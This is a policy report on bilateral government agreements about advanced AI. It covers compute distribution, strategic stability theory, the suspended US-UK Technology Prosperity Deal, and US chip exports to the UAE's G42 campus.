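# Bilateral agreements on advanced AI: shared hardware, joint institutes, military work and strategic stability

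## What states exchange in agreements on advanced AI, and what strategic stability means

A bilateral agreement on advanced AI sets out what two governments will do together, allow each other to do, or refrain from doing with the most capable AI systems and the resources that go into them. Many take the form of a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of intentions that is usually not legally binding. These agreements can cover chip sales, data centre construction, shared research computers, joint institutes, military software and emergency contact lines. Some partners are old allies, some are seller and customer, and a few, above all the United States and China, are military rivals. Because governments expect AI to matter in war, the subject also draws on nuclear deterrence theory, which can help assess whether a new technology, or an agreement about it, makes war and arms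 races more likely.

### The inputs to advanced AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer creates it in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust billions of numbers until the model handles its training data well. The finished numbers are the model weights, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Compute, the processing power the chips supply, is needed for training and for every use of the model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo urging mid-sized countries to build a frontier model together, names compute, talent and data as the core inputs. Electricity is also an input, and so are finished weights, which one state can give to another.

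| Input | Ways to give it | Ways to lend it | Ways to withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Allow their export | Rent out remote access | Refuse an export licence |
| Electricity and sites | Connect a partner's data centre to the grid | Reserve capacity for a partner's firms | Delay permits or connections |
| Data | Hand over copies | Let outside researchers work on it in place | Restrict transfers |
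| Model weights | Copy the file | Serve the model from the owner's computers | Keep the weights closed or cut off service |
| Skilled people | Let them emigrate | Fund fellowships and secondments | Refuse visas or bar them from projects |

Chips give a few governments unusual leverage because few firms make them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and chips designed by the American company Nvidia account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. A government with authority over such firms can require an export licence, which permits them to send a controlled item to a named destination or buyer, and can refuse to grant one.

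Lending works because a chip and its user can be in different countries. The compute analyst Lennart Heim said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a missile has to be in its owner's hands, whereas a company can build a data centre in Malaysia and use it from somewhere else. According to the research group Epoch AI, American rules generally let Chinese customers rent compute located outside China, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions lists.

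Companies, rather than governments, own most of this hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Washington therefore often contributes to an agreement by giving companies permission or incentives, rather than by shipping hardware of its own. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and shows how much ownership and location can differ. Companies headquartered in Switzerland occupy nine positions in the chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese firms occupy one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. The two countries therefore have different things to offer a partner, though Liu and Turobov caution that neither hosting part of the chain nor being home to its companies amounts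 to government control.

Electricity is the input that a host country is best placed to supply. *The Weakest Link*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, estimates that data centres consumed between 184 and 231 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2024 and about 140 in China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of data centres in different countries and finds that the date a site gets power matters more than any other factor. A year's delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost it. A country that can connect a site quickly therefore has something to offer even if it makes no chips and trains no models.

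Data and people are more widely spread. Abecassis and colleagues point out that most training data is already public, and that the expensive part is labelling by experts, a cost several states could share. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Model weights are the easiest input to move and the hardest to recall, because the recipient can keep copies. Companies that keep their weights closed sell access through their own servers and can restrict or end it. Even models that anyone can download may carry conditions. For example, the licence for Meta's Llama rules out most military uses.

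### How countries divide the world's compute

Policy debates most often cite figures of about 75% of global AI compute for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. Abecassis and colleagues published these figures in November 2025, citing Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters by location as of May 2025. The list of clusters was far from complete. A chart in their memo shows about 1.4 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work) for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 together, while Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million.

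A newer count, published in October 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on customs records and estimates of domestic production. According to this count, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the count, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but a much smaller share of the computing power because it relies on weaker chips, partly as a result of export controls.

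The 15% and 10% figures for China measure different things, so they are not evidence of a decline. A count by owner gives an even lower figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, perhaps a third of all the compute in the country, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

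Every method puts the United States far ahead in AI compute, and most other rich countries hold very little. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to contain less compute than the single cluster Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in Indiana. As of mid-2026, Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large site in operation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new capacity doubles every nine months, so these shares can change.

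### What allies, suppliers, hosts and rivals want

Allies can exchange the widest range of things. The United States and the United Kingdom, for example, signed a Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025 that includes joint work on AI. The stronger partner looks for what it lacks at home. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that no single democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and they want a coalition to pool its land, power generation, capital and supply chains. The weaker partner wants reliable access to advanced AI. Abecassis and colleagues describe its position as a choice between dependency and weakness. A state that adopts American or Chinese models risks theft of its data, worse terms of trade and loss of access in a dispute, but it may fall behind in its economy and defence if it avoids them.

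One proposal is for mid-sized states to train models together and share the cost. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, but the cost of training it is the same whether one country uses it or ten. The cost of the leading training run is projected to rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, so sharing it looks increasingly attractive.

The bargain between a supplier of technology and a host country is narrower, and each side has reason to watch the other. In the partnership between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, American chips go to data centres in the Gulf. The host offers energy, money and speed, and wants advanced compute on its own soil and a place in the industry. The supplier wants customers, sites and a host that builds on its technology rather than a competitor's, but it also wants to limit the host's compute. The Center for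 a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, recommended that the United States keep working with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to ensure that neither country overtakes the United States in compute (CNAS, 2025).

Rivals have little wish to strengthen each other, so they mostly exchange information and restraint. The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is an example. Each government wants early word of the other's accidents, some assurance about the other's intentions, and limits that bind the other at least as tightly as itself. In a 1960 essay that the journal *Dædalus* later reprinted, the American economist Thomas Schelling saw no contradiction in a state thinking hard about its own military posture while also thinking about collaborating with its enemies to improve that posture (Schelling (2005), *Reciprocal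 measures for arms stabilization*).

### Strategic stability

Schelling is also the main source for the idea of stability. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), he and the political scientist Morton Halperin assumed that nuclear weapons could themselves bring on a war that neither superpower wanted. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* quotes their line that both sides were "to some extent trapped by our military technology". Their solution was mutual vulnerability. If neither side could destroy the other's nuclear force by attacking first, an attacker could expect ruinous retaliation and had no reason to strike. As the historian Wilson (2019) puts it in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, stability in this sense came from protecting the weapons that each side would use to retaliate. Submarines and hardened silos provided that protection.

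Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first during a confrontation (crisis stability) or to build up arms in peacetime (arms-race stability). *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) takes these two parts from Edward Warner, an American arms-control negotiator. Warner also recorded looser uses of the term, to mean either the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear states or peaceful relations in general.

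Crisis stability depends on whether two rivals' fears of attack reinforce each other. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could reason their way into war simply because each feared what the other feared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would lose 100 if its rival struck first but only 50 if it struck first itself, because its attack would destroy half of the missiles the rival could fire back. It would lose nothing if neither attacked. If the state puts the chance of an attack by its rival at *p*, its expected loss is 100*p* if it waits and 50 if it strikes, so it does better to strike once *p* exceeds one half. The rival can make the same calculation and knows that the state can too, which gives it a reason to raise its own estimate of the chance of attack. If both sides move their missiles out of reach of a first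 strike, each would lose close to 100 whoever began, and striking would make sense only when an attack was all but certain.

Fear of an imminent Soviet nuclear attack led the Chinese defence minister, Lin Biao, to put China's nuclear forces on alert on 18 October 1969, at the height of a border crisis with the Soviet Union. An alert makes weapons harder to destroy. It can also look like preparation for an attack, Acton observes, and scattering mobile weapons raises the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

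The Soviet build-up of 1962 is an example of the slower process. Until then the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been content with a small long-range nuclear force. Early that year he learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. In Acton's account, fear for the survival of Soviet forces then helped to persuade him to authorise a major build-up of long-range weapons and, as a quicker measure, to send existing missiles to Cuba. This was a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and lead it to respond. Moscow placed the missiles in Cuba partly to protect itself, but Washington saw them as a threat. A state that watches two others pool their AI could react in the same way.

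Cutting weapons can reduce stability. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling warned that taking surprise attack into account can reverse the conclusions of ordinary disarmament thinking, and used a limit on missiles as his example. Suppose each missile has an even chance of destroying one of the enemy's, and a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. If each side has 200, about 100 survive a first strike. If a treaty cut both sides to 50, about 25 would survive, and a first strike would become more tempting.

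Critics have long complained that the theory of strategic stability explains too little. In 1988, Stephen Prowse and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter objected that the mistaken expectation of an attack is not the main reason countries go to war. Acton agrees, but replies that the theory is about what happens after relations have broken down, when it would be better if no country felt pressure to shoot first. That seems right, but it also means that stability in this sense can't be expected to prevent the breakdown itself.

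Governments also define "strategic stability" differently. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) notes that the narrow definition stays close to a joint Soviet-American statement on nuclear arms. Russian officials have since broadened the term to cover conventional forces. In much of the Chinese literature that Acton surveyed, stability requires balance and symmetry, so the term cannot describe relations between China and a much stronger United States. A Chinese negotiator could make the same argument about AI, since the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China.

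### How advanced AI could disturb stability

One worry is that AI will speed up military decisions. Software that sorts warning data, proposes targets or steers weapons works in seconds, and a government that expects its rival to act that fast has a reason to hand more of its own response to machines. Its leaders then have less time to discover that a warning is false. Acton lists pressure, miscalculation, misperception and poor communication among the causes of crisis instability that Cold War models tended to leave out because analysts could not easily quantify them. Having less time to decide could make each of these worse.

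AI might also expose the forces that a state counts on for retaliation. Missile submarines and mobile launchers survive because the enemy cannot find them, but a system that searches satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted signals might find them. AI-assisted cyberattacks might cut the links leaders use to give orders. Acton described a similar problem in 2013 with precise conventional missiles, which could hit nuclear forces before launch, and with missile defences, which could stop the few missiles that survived. He added that such fears can create pressure to strike early whether or not they are technically justified. A state that merely suspects its submarines can now be found may put them on alert or build more.

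The remaining worry is that a lead in AI could widen without limit. Developers use their models to help build the next ones, so the country with the best models may also improve them fastest. Abecassis and colleagues warn that this could dramatically widen the gaps between states. A few months' advantage might then become a lasting military one. A government that believed this would have reason to race even if it had no quarrel with its rival. If it was losing the race, it might also be tempted to attack while it still could.

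## Legal form: what the documents commit governments to

An agreement can ease or worsen such fears only if the governments that sign it act on it, and they have more reason to do so when it is legally binding. The title alone doesn't determine whether it is, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the states call it. Drafters show whether they intend an agreement to be binding through their choice of words. In British practice, a treaty has "parties" that "shall" do things and it "enters into force", while a memorandum of understanding (MoU) has "participants" that "will" or "intend to" do things and it "comes into effect".

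### Forms of agreement

| Form | Approval in the United States | Approval in Britain | Binding? | How it ends, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | President or a department | Ministers | Normally not | Either side drops it, with some loss of reputation |
| MoU | Department or agency, sometimes the president | Ministers or officials | Usually not | Notice, if the text asks for it; joint work stops |
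| Framework | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Sometimes | As the text provides; deals that rest on it may fall too |
| Executive agreement | President, under existing powers or with a majority in both houses of Congress | As for a treaty | Yes | Notice as the text provides; leaving early breaches international law |
| Treaty | President, once two-thirds of the Senate consent | Government, usually after 21 sitting days before Parliament | Yes | Notice as the text provides; leaving early breaches international law |

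Of these forms, a joint declaration, which Britain and Ukraine chose for cooperation on military AI, commits governments to the least. A framework, which may or may not be binding, sets general terms and leaves the details to later documents. "Executive agreement" is a term of American constitutional law for an agreement that does not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate but binds the United States towards its partner just as a treaty does. Neither Congress nor Parliament votes on an ordinary MoU. Since 2023, however, the State Department has had to send Congress the text of non-binding documents that are likely to matter for foreign policy.

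Governments can also withdraw from binding agreements. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and neither Congress nor the courts stopped him. A notice period gives the other party time to adjust. If a state stops performing a treaty without withdrawing, its partner has a legal claim and grounds to suspend its own obligations, although often no court has the power to hear the case. Failing to perform an MoU has only political consequences.

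### The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal, clause by clause

The United States and Britain signed their Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* gives the full text in four sections. The purpose in Section I is "to enable collaboration" in AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technologies.

Section II lists the areas of cooperation. On AI, the two governments intend to set up joint research programmes between their science agencies, build AI models for space missions, advance "pro-innovation" policy and promote exports of the "full stack of chips, data centers, and models". The list also covers access to research computers and closer work between the two national AI institutes. No AI item includes a date, a sum of money or a quantity. The nuclear list is more specific, with goals for regulators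 to review reactor designs within two years and license sites within one, and for both countries to be fully independent of Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028.

BritishAmerican Business' *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by a transatlantic trade association, counts 27 commitments in the MoU, but almost every operative sentence uses "intend to" or "are expected to", which is weaker than a commitment. The White House's announcement on the day of the signing, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, used firmer language, saying that the deal "commits the UK" to give up Russian fuel and "establishes" a flagship programme of AI for science. In the MoU, both are areas in which the governments hope to work together.

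The clause that later mattered most, in Section III, says the MoU becomes operative "alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade framework from May 2025 that covers tariffs, farm goods, steel and medicines. The MoU does not define substantive progress or set a procedure for deciding whether there has been any, so each government can judge for itself whether the other has done enough. Like the MoU, the trade framework is not binding. Its general terms, published by the White House (2025), state that the document "does not constitute a legally binding agreement".

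Under Section III, the MoU creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither government to spend anything, and all cooperation must comply with existing national law. An American agency that wants to run a joint project must therefore fund it from its own budget and have the authority under its own statutes. The two governments can amend the text by written mutual decision. Either can leave by giving written notice, and if they can't agree on an end date, the MoU ends 180 days after the notice. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, described it as a "political and policy-level understanding" in a parliamentary answer, which Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026) reproduces.

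Under Section IV, the governments intend to convene a working group of ministers within six months of the MoU becoming operative and to hold formal reviews every year from that date. Counted from the signature, the deadlines would be 18 March 2026 for the working group and 18 September 2026 for the first review, but neither applies if the MoU has not become operative.

### Suspension and partial revival

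The United States suspended the deal within three months. On 16 December 2025 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Britain must make "substantial progress" in trade talks before work could resume, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) quotes an American statement describing the action as "in line with Section III". The United States did not need to use the exit clause, so the requirement for 180 days' notice did not protect Britain.

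Accounts of the American grievances differ. *The New York Times* reported frustration with Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and food safety restrictions, according to a Reuters story in Free Malaysia Today, *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). The *Financial Times* emphasised rules for food and industrial goods. British witnesses played down all of these links when MPs questioned them in March 2026, according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade with the US, India and EU* (2026). Kate Joseph, a trade official who had been in the negotiating room, said that the digital tax had not been a big feature of the trade talks and that online safety had hardly come up, though the Americans had complained about the tax to other parts of the British government. The industry body techUK had told the committee that the tax was "on the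 table". Kratsios's statement leaves little doubt that the obstacle was trade, whichever rule mattered most, and none of the disputes had much to do with AI research.

The civil nuclear part was the first to resume. The trade minister, Chris Bryant, wrote in a May 2026 letter, excerpted in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade* (2026), that the two governments had reopened it in January. On 25 February, Christy reported for Reuters that the *Financial Times* had described a tentative restart, with talks on nuclear technology and a joint fusion summit. In March, Bryant told MPs that quantum research was still moving forward. The committee's chair replied that witnesses had described the quantum benchmarking work as stalled, and Bryant then gave a fusion project as his example.

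The working group had not met by the six-month mark. Joseph confirmed on 9 March that it had not met, and Bryant's letter said it would meet only once cooperation resumed in full. When an MP asked again, the answer of 5 June, in UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), mentioned continuing "ministerial-level discussions" but gave no date for the group to meet.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026) announced two agreements to be signed on 14 September: a supercomputing partnership between the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, and a joint statement on regulating fusion. Nine days later, Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported a separate partnership between the two defence ministries on AI and autonomous systems. At the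 end of October, Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026) still described the revival as partial, with efforts to settle the digital tax and online safety disputes stalled.

Those disputes have grown. The digital services tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, and is officially forecast to raise about £1 billion in 2026–27. President Trump has threatened 100% tariffs on countries with such taxes. Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* that in August 2026 the government of Andy Burnham, who had recently replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, said it was willing to discuss the tax. Campaigners responded with an open letter, published in Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services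 tax* (2026), urging the government to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies. Britain might now change its tax law in return for concessions that include reviving a memorandum with no legal force.

### The company investments, and who gained

Most of the money associated with the deal was private investment announced alongside the MoU rather than included in it. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and others announced £31 billion, mainly for AI infrastructure. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) noted that these plans were generally believed to be safe when the agreement was suspended.

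Some were then paused or dropped for other reasons. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data centre project due to start with 8,000 AI chips and possibly grow to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed. In October, International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026) reported that Microsoft had ended its contract for a supercomputer that the British firm Nscale planned in Loughton, Essex, where grid connection delays threatened the project. Expensive power and slow connections would have been just as much of a problem under a binding treaty, unless it had committed Britain to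 fixing them.

The British government argues that the deal has produced results. Bryant told MPs that some projects "would not have happened without that co-operation" between the two governments, and rejected the suggestion that the 7,600 jobs the government had promised were coming anyway. Joseph argued that much of the deal involves helping companies work together, and that this continued during the pause. Ministers still thought well enough of the model in June 2026 that Peter Kyle, the business secretary, proposed a similar partnership with the European Union (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*).

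Critics see the UK-US deal as publicity. Computer Weekly's *Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'* argues that politicians like MoUs because they can make important-sounding announcements without real commitments, and accuses the government of selling out British talent to large American companies. ITPro's *It's a strikingly unequal partnership* grants that British businesses benefit but concludes that the United States benefits more. Kirkwood doubts that Britain will gain much and worries that it will trade away its power to regulate technology companies.

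The evidence on the investments favours the critics. Several investors told the committee that they were already putting money into Britain because of market demand and the rule of law, and that the deals had not been decisive. Bryant conceded that companies might have announced some of the investments earlier and were happy to join a package. The government has a better case on research, because agencies need political permission to work together, but the visible results after a year are mostly in fusion.

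### The deals with Japan and South Korea

The United States signed two more Technology Prosperity Deals in October 2025, with Japan on the 28th and South Korea on the 29th. The Japanese document is a "memorandum of cooperation" and the Korean one an MoU. Like the British deal, both record intentions and create no legal obligations. Much of their AI wording is also close to the British text. All three deals include pro-innovation policy, exports of the full stack of AI technology, and work between the American AI standards centre and the partner's AI institute.

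The differences reflect what Washington wanted from each country. Only the British deal has a long chapter on nuclear fission. The two Asian deals cover space and the supply chains for medicines and biotechnology at greater length. South Korea also agreed to wording about easing the operating burdens on technology companies and digital platforms and lowering barriers to new ways of hosting data. American firms had complained for years about Korean rules on both. The Korean deal therefore addresses part of the dispute over digital regulation, in wording that American officials can cite but not enforce. Britain's dispute with Washington over digital regulation was left out of the technology deal and later helped to stop it.

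### Binding nuclear agreements

Britain has relied on informal American commitments before, in its work on the atomic bomb. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill arranged this wartime cooperation in secret, and in September 1944 they initialled a note saying that full collaboration should continue after the war until both sides agreed to end it. Congress did not know about these promises, and in 1946 it passed the McMahon Act, which ended the collaboration by barring the government from sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country.

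The US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 restored nuclear cooperation between the two countries on a firmer legal basis. Congress first amended US law to allow it. The amendment took effect on 2 July 1958, the governments signed the agreement the next day, and it was in force by 4 August. The agreement binds both states and has lasted 68 years.

The exit terms help to explain why. The agreement continues until both governments decide to end it. Either government alone can end only the article on exchanging information, and only at the end of a fixed term, with a year's notice. The first term was ten years, and later terms are five. The governments also had to renew an article added in 1959, on transfers of nuclear materials and equipment, to keep it in force until they removed its expiry date in 2024. But each side shares only what it judges will help its own defence without unreasonable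 risk, so a reluctant government could legally share less and less.

American civil nuclear agreements are a closer model for selling technology to a host country. Under Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, American companies generally cannot export reactors or reactor fuel to a country that lacks such an agreement. The president submits each "123 agreement" to Congress, and it can take effect after 90 days in session unless both houses pass a resolution against it. The law sets nine conditions, and several of them outlive the agreement:

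- International safeguards continue for as long as the partner holds the material or equipment, even if the agreement has ended.
- The partner needs American consent to pass material on to a third country, to enrich it or to reprocess it.
- The United States can demand its material and equipment back if the partner tests a nuclear explosive or breaks its safeguards commitments.

Nuclear cooperation agreements commonly run for 30 years, which suits power stations that need fuel for decades. The agreements last mostly because of US law, which bars exports without one. A partner that withdraws therefore loses its supplier, and a president cannot waive the statute's conditions by signing a more lenient memorandum. An AI agreement could borrow much of this. Consent before resale and a right of return would make sense for chips, which a supplier can count and take back, but would do little to control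 model weights, which are easily copied.

### What a non-binding deal can achieve

The trade framework behind the suspended Technology Prosperity Deal is the best evidence that non-binding agreements can work, because it has no more legal force than the deal and parts of it were carried out. *UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal One-Year Progress Review* (Lentini and Adam, 2026), written for BritishAmerican Business, assessed the framework's commitments after a year. Britain opened a duty-free quota for 13,000 tonnes of American beef. The United States set aside the same amount for British beef and published the legal notice on 31 December 2025, two weeks after it had suspended the technology deal. Aerospace trade became tariff-free, and the two governments agreed a text on medicine prices. But the promised relief for steel and aluminium never arrived, and most of the promises on technical standards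 stalled.

Lentini and Adam conclude that the framework did best with a clear political priority, a defined sector and a shared benefit. The beef clause also had a number, a deadline and an official on each side with the legal power to carry it out. The AI clauses of the technology deal have no number or deadline. The two governments could add both without a treaty, because this weakness is separate from the clauses' legal status.

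Defenders of non-binding deals say they are faster and more flexible. Ministers can sign an MoU without waiting for a legislature, though binding agreements can also move quickly. The Mutual Defence Agreement came into force a month after signature once Congress was willing. Flexibility let the two governments restart the nuclear work in January 2026 without renegotiating anything, but it had also made the suspension easy.

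An MoU can also prompt agencies to act, although it gives them no new legal powers. On the day of the signing, the American telecommunications agency NTIA (2025) announced its own memorandum with a British department to carry out part of the deal. Civil servants can more easily share data or staff with a foreign counterpart when the president has publicly endorsed the idea. Agencies that have begun to cooperate may continue through a political quarrel, as some of the scientists and companies seem to have done here.

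None of this helps a partner that must spend heavily before it sees a return. Lentini and Adam report that every new American tariff announcement leaves British firms asking whether the framework's promises still hold. A joint research project can survive that uncertainty, because either side can stop without losing much. A country that builds power stations and data centres for American chips can't move them if the chips stop coming, and 180 days' notice would help it little.

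## Chip exports and data-centre campuses in a partner country

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is taking this risk on a large scale. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is building a data-centre campus there with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, which would make it the largest outside the United States. American companies will run much of it, and the UAE has promised to keep its American chips from reaching Chinese users. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company and the state are hard to separate.

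### From framework to first shipment

Earlier American rules would not have allowed such a project. In late 2023 the Biden administration in effect barred sales of Nvidia's best chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Both had close ties with Chinese technology firms, and officials feared that the chips would end up in China, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations. In January 2025 the same administration issued its "AI diffusion rule", which would have capped the number of chips that most countries could buy. The Trump administration rescinded the rule on 13 May 2025. Two days later President Trump attended the unveiling of the campus in Abu Dhabi.

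The governments called their agreement the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. According to the official summary, the US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the United States would support the launch of a 1-gigawatt data centre, the first part of the campus, if it met American security standards. The two governments would also make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and would set up a working group within 30 days. The department's press release for the unveiling, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), adds that G42 will build the campus and operate it with American companies, and that the compute is reserved for "US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) "and approved cloud service providers".

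Neither document specifies how many chips would be exported. The usual figure of up to 500,000 top chips a year comes from press reports of a preliminary agreement that week. G42 would get a fifth of them, or 100,000, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats that relies on Reuters for these numbers.

G42 then waited a year for its first chips, because exporters still needed a licence for every sale of advanced AI chips to the UAE. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that the first licences, in October 2025, went only to American companies such as Oracle. On 19 November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a state-owned Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The GB300 was then Nvidia's most advanced product. Pietsch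 (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would monitor them.

In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* puts the country's total commitment to the United States at $1.4 trillion. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the ambassador listed data centres, energy systems, chip factories and critical minerals among the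 investments. Washington seems to have treated the pledge as a condition of the chip exports. The Commerce Department reportedly released licences only after pressing the UAE to fulfil it, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an article critical of the arrangement.

Al Otaiba confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived, without saying how many. In early July it was still the only batch known to have reached G42.

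### What export group A:5 allows, and to whom

American export rules sort countries into groups. Until July 2026 the UAE was in groups D:3 and D:4, for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, respectively. A rule that took effect on 10 July removed it from both and added it to A:5, a group for close partners that includes South Korea, India and many European states. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

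Exporters shipping to countries in group A:5 can normally use a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. It lets them ship many sensitive goods without applying for a licence each time, if the goods, the buyer and the paperwork meet set conditions. For the UAE, it covers some military items, commercial satellites, and equipment for oil production, desalination and nuclear power.

AI chips follow a separate rule, and A:5 status alone does not exempt them from licensing. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), they still require a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list.

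| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under the exception | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
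| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No | No | BIS intends to review its applications favourably |
| Anyone else | No | No | May ask to join the list; Commerce decides within 30 days |

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. The rule does not define the phrase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The phrase could mean incorporating in Delaware, having mostly American shareholders, or something stricter.

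Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. That is fair for those two, at least until April, but any other Emirati company still needs a licence. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, complained of "inaccurate" commentary and said the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

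### Planned, approved and delivered

Announcements about the Gulf often run together what companies hope to build, what Washington has allowed and what has arrived.

| | Planned | Approved | Delivered or built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus in Abu Dhabi | 5 gigawatts, starting with the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE; first 200 megawatts due in 2026 | Framework of May 2025 | Two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, not yet in operation |
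| Chips for the UAE | Up to 500,000 a year | Licences for American companies from October 2025 | Unclear |
| G42's share | 100,000 a year | Up to 35,000; no licence needed from July 2026 to April 2027 | A first batch of unknown size by May 2026 |
| Chips for Humain | 600,000 over three years | Up to 35,000 | Some Nvidia chips in December 2025; AMD systems running by August 2026 |

In the latest news from the site, G42's data centre company, Khazna, announced on 8 December 2026 that it had finished the two buildings (Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*). They are now entering commissioning, the testing of power, cooling and equipment before use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. On its website, the embassy promises 500 megawatts in 2026, which looks unachievable.

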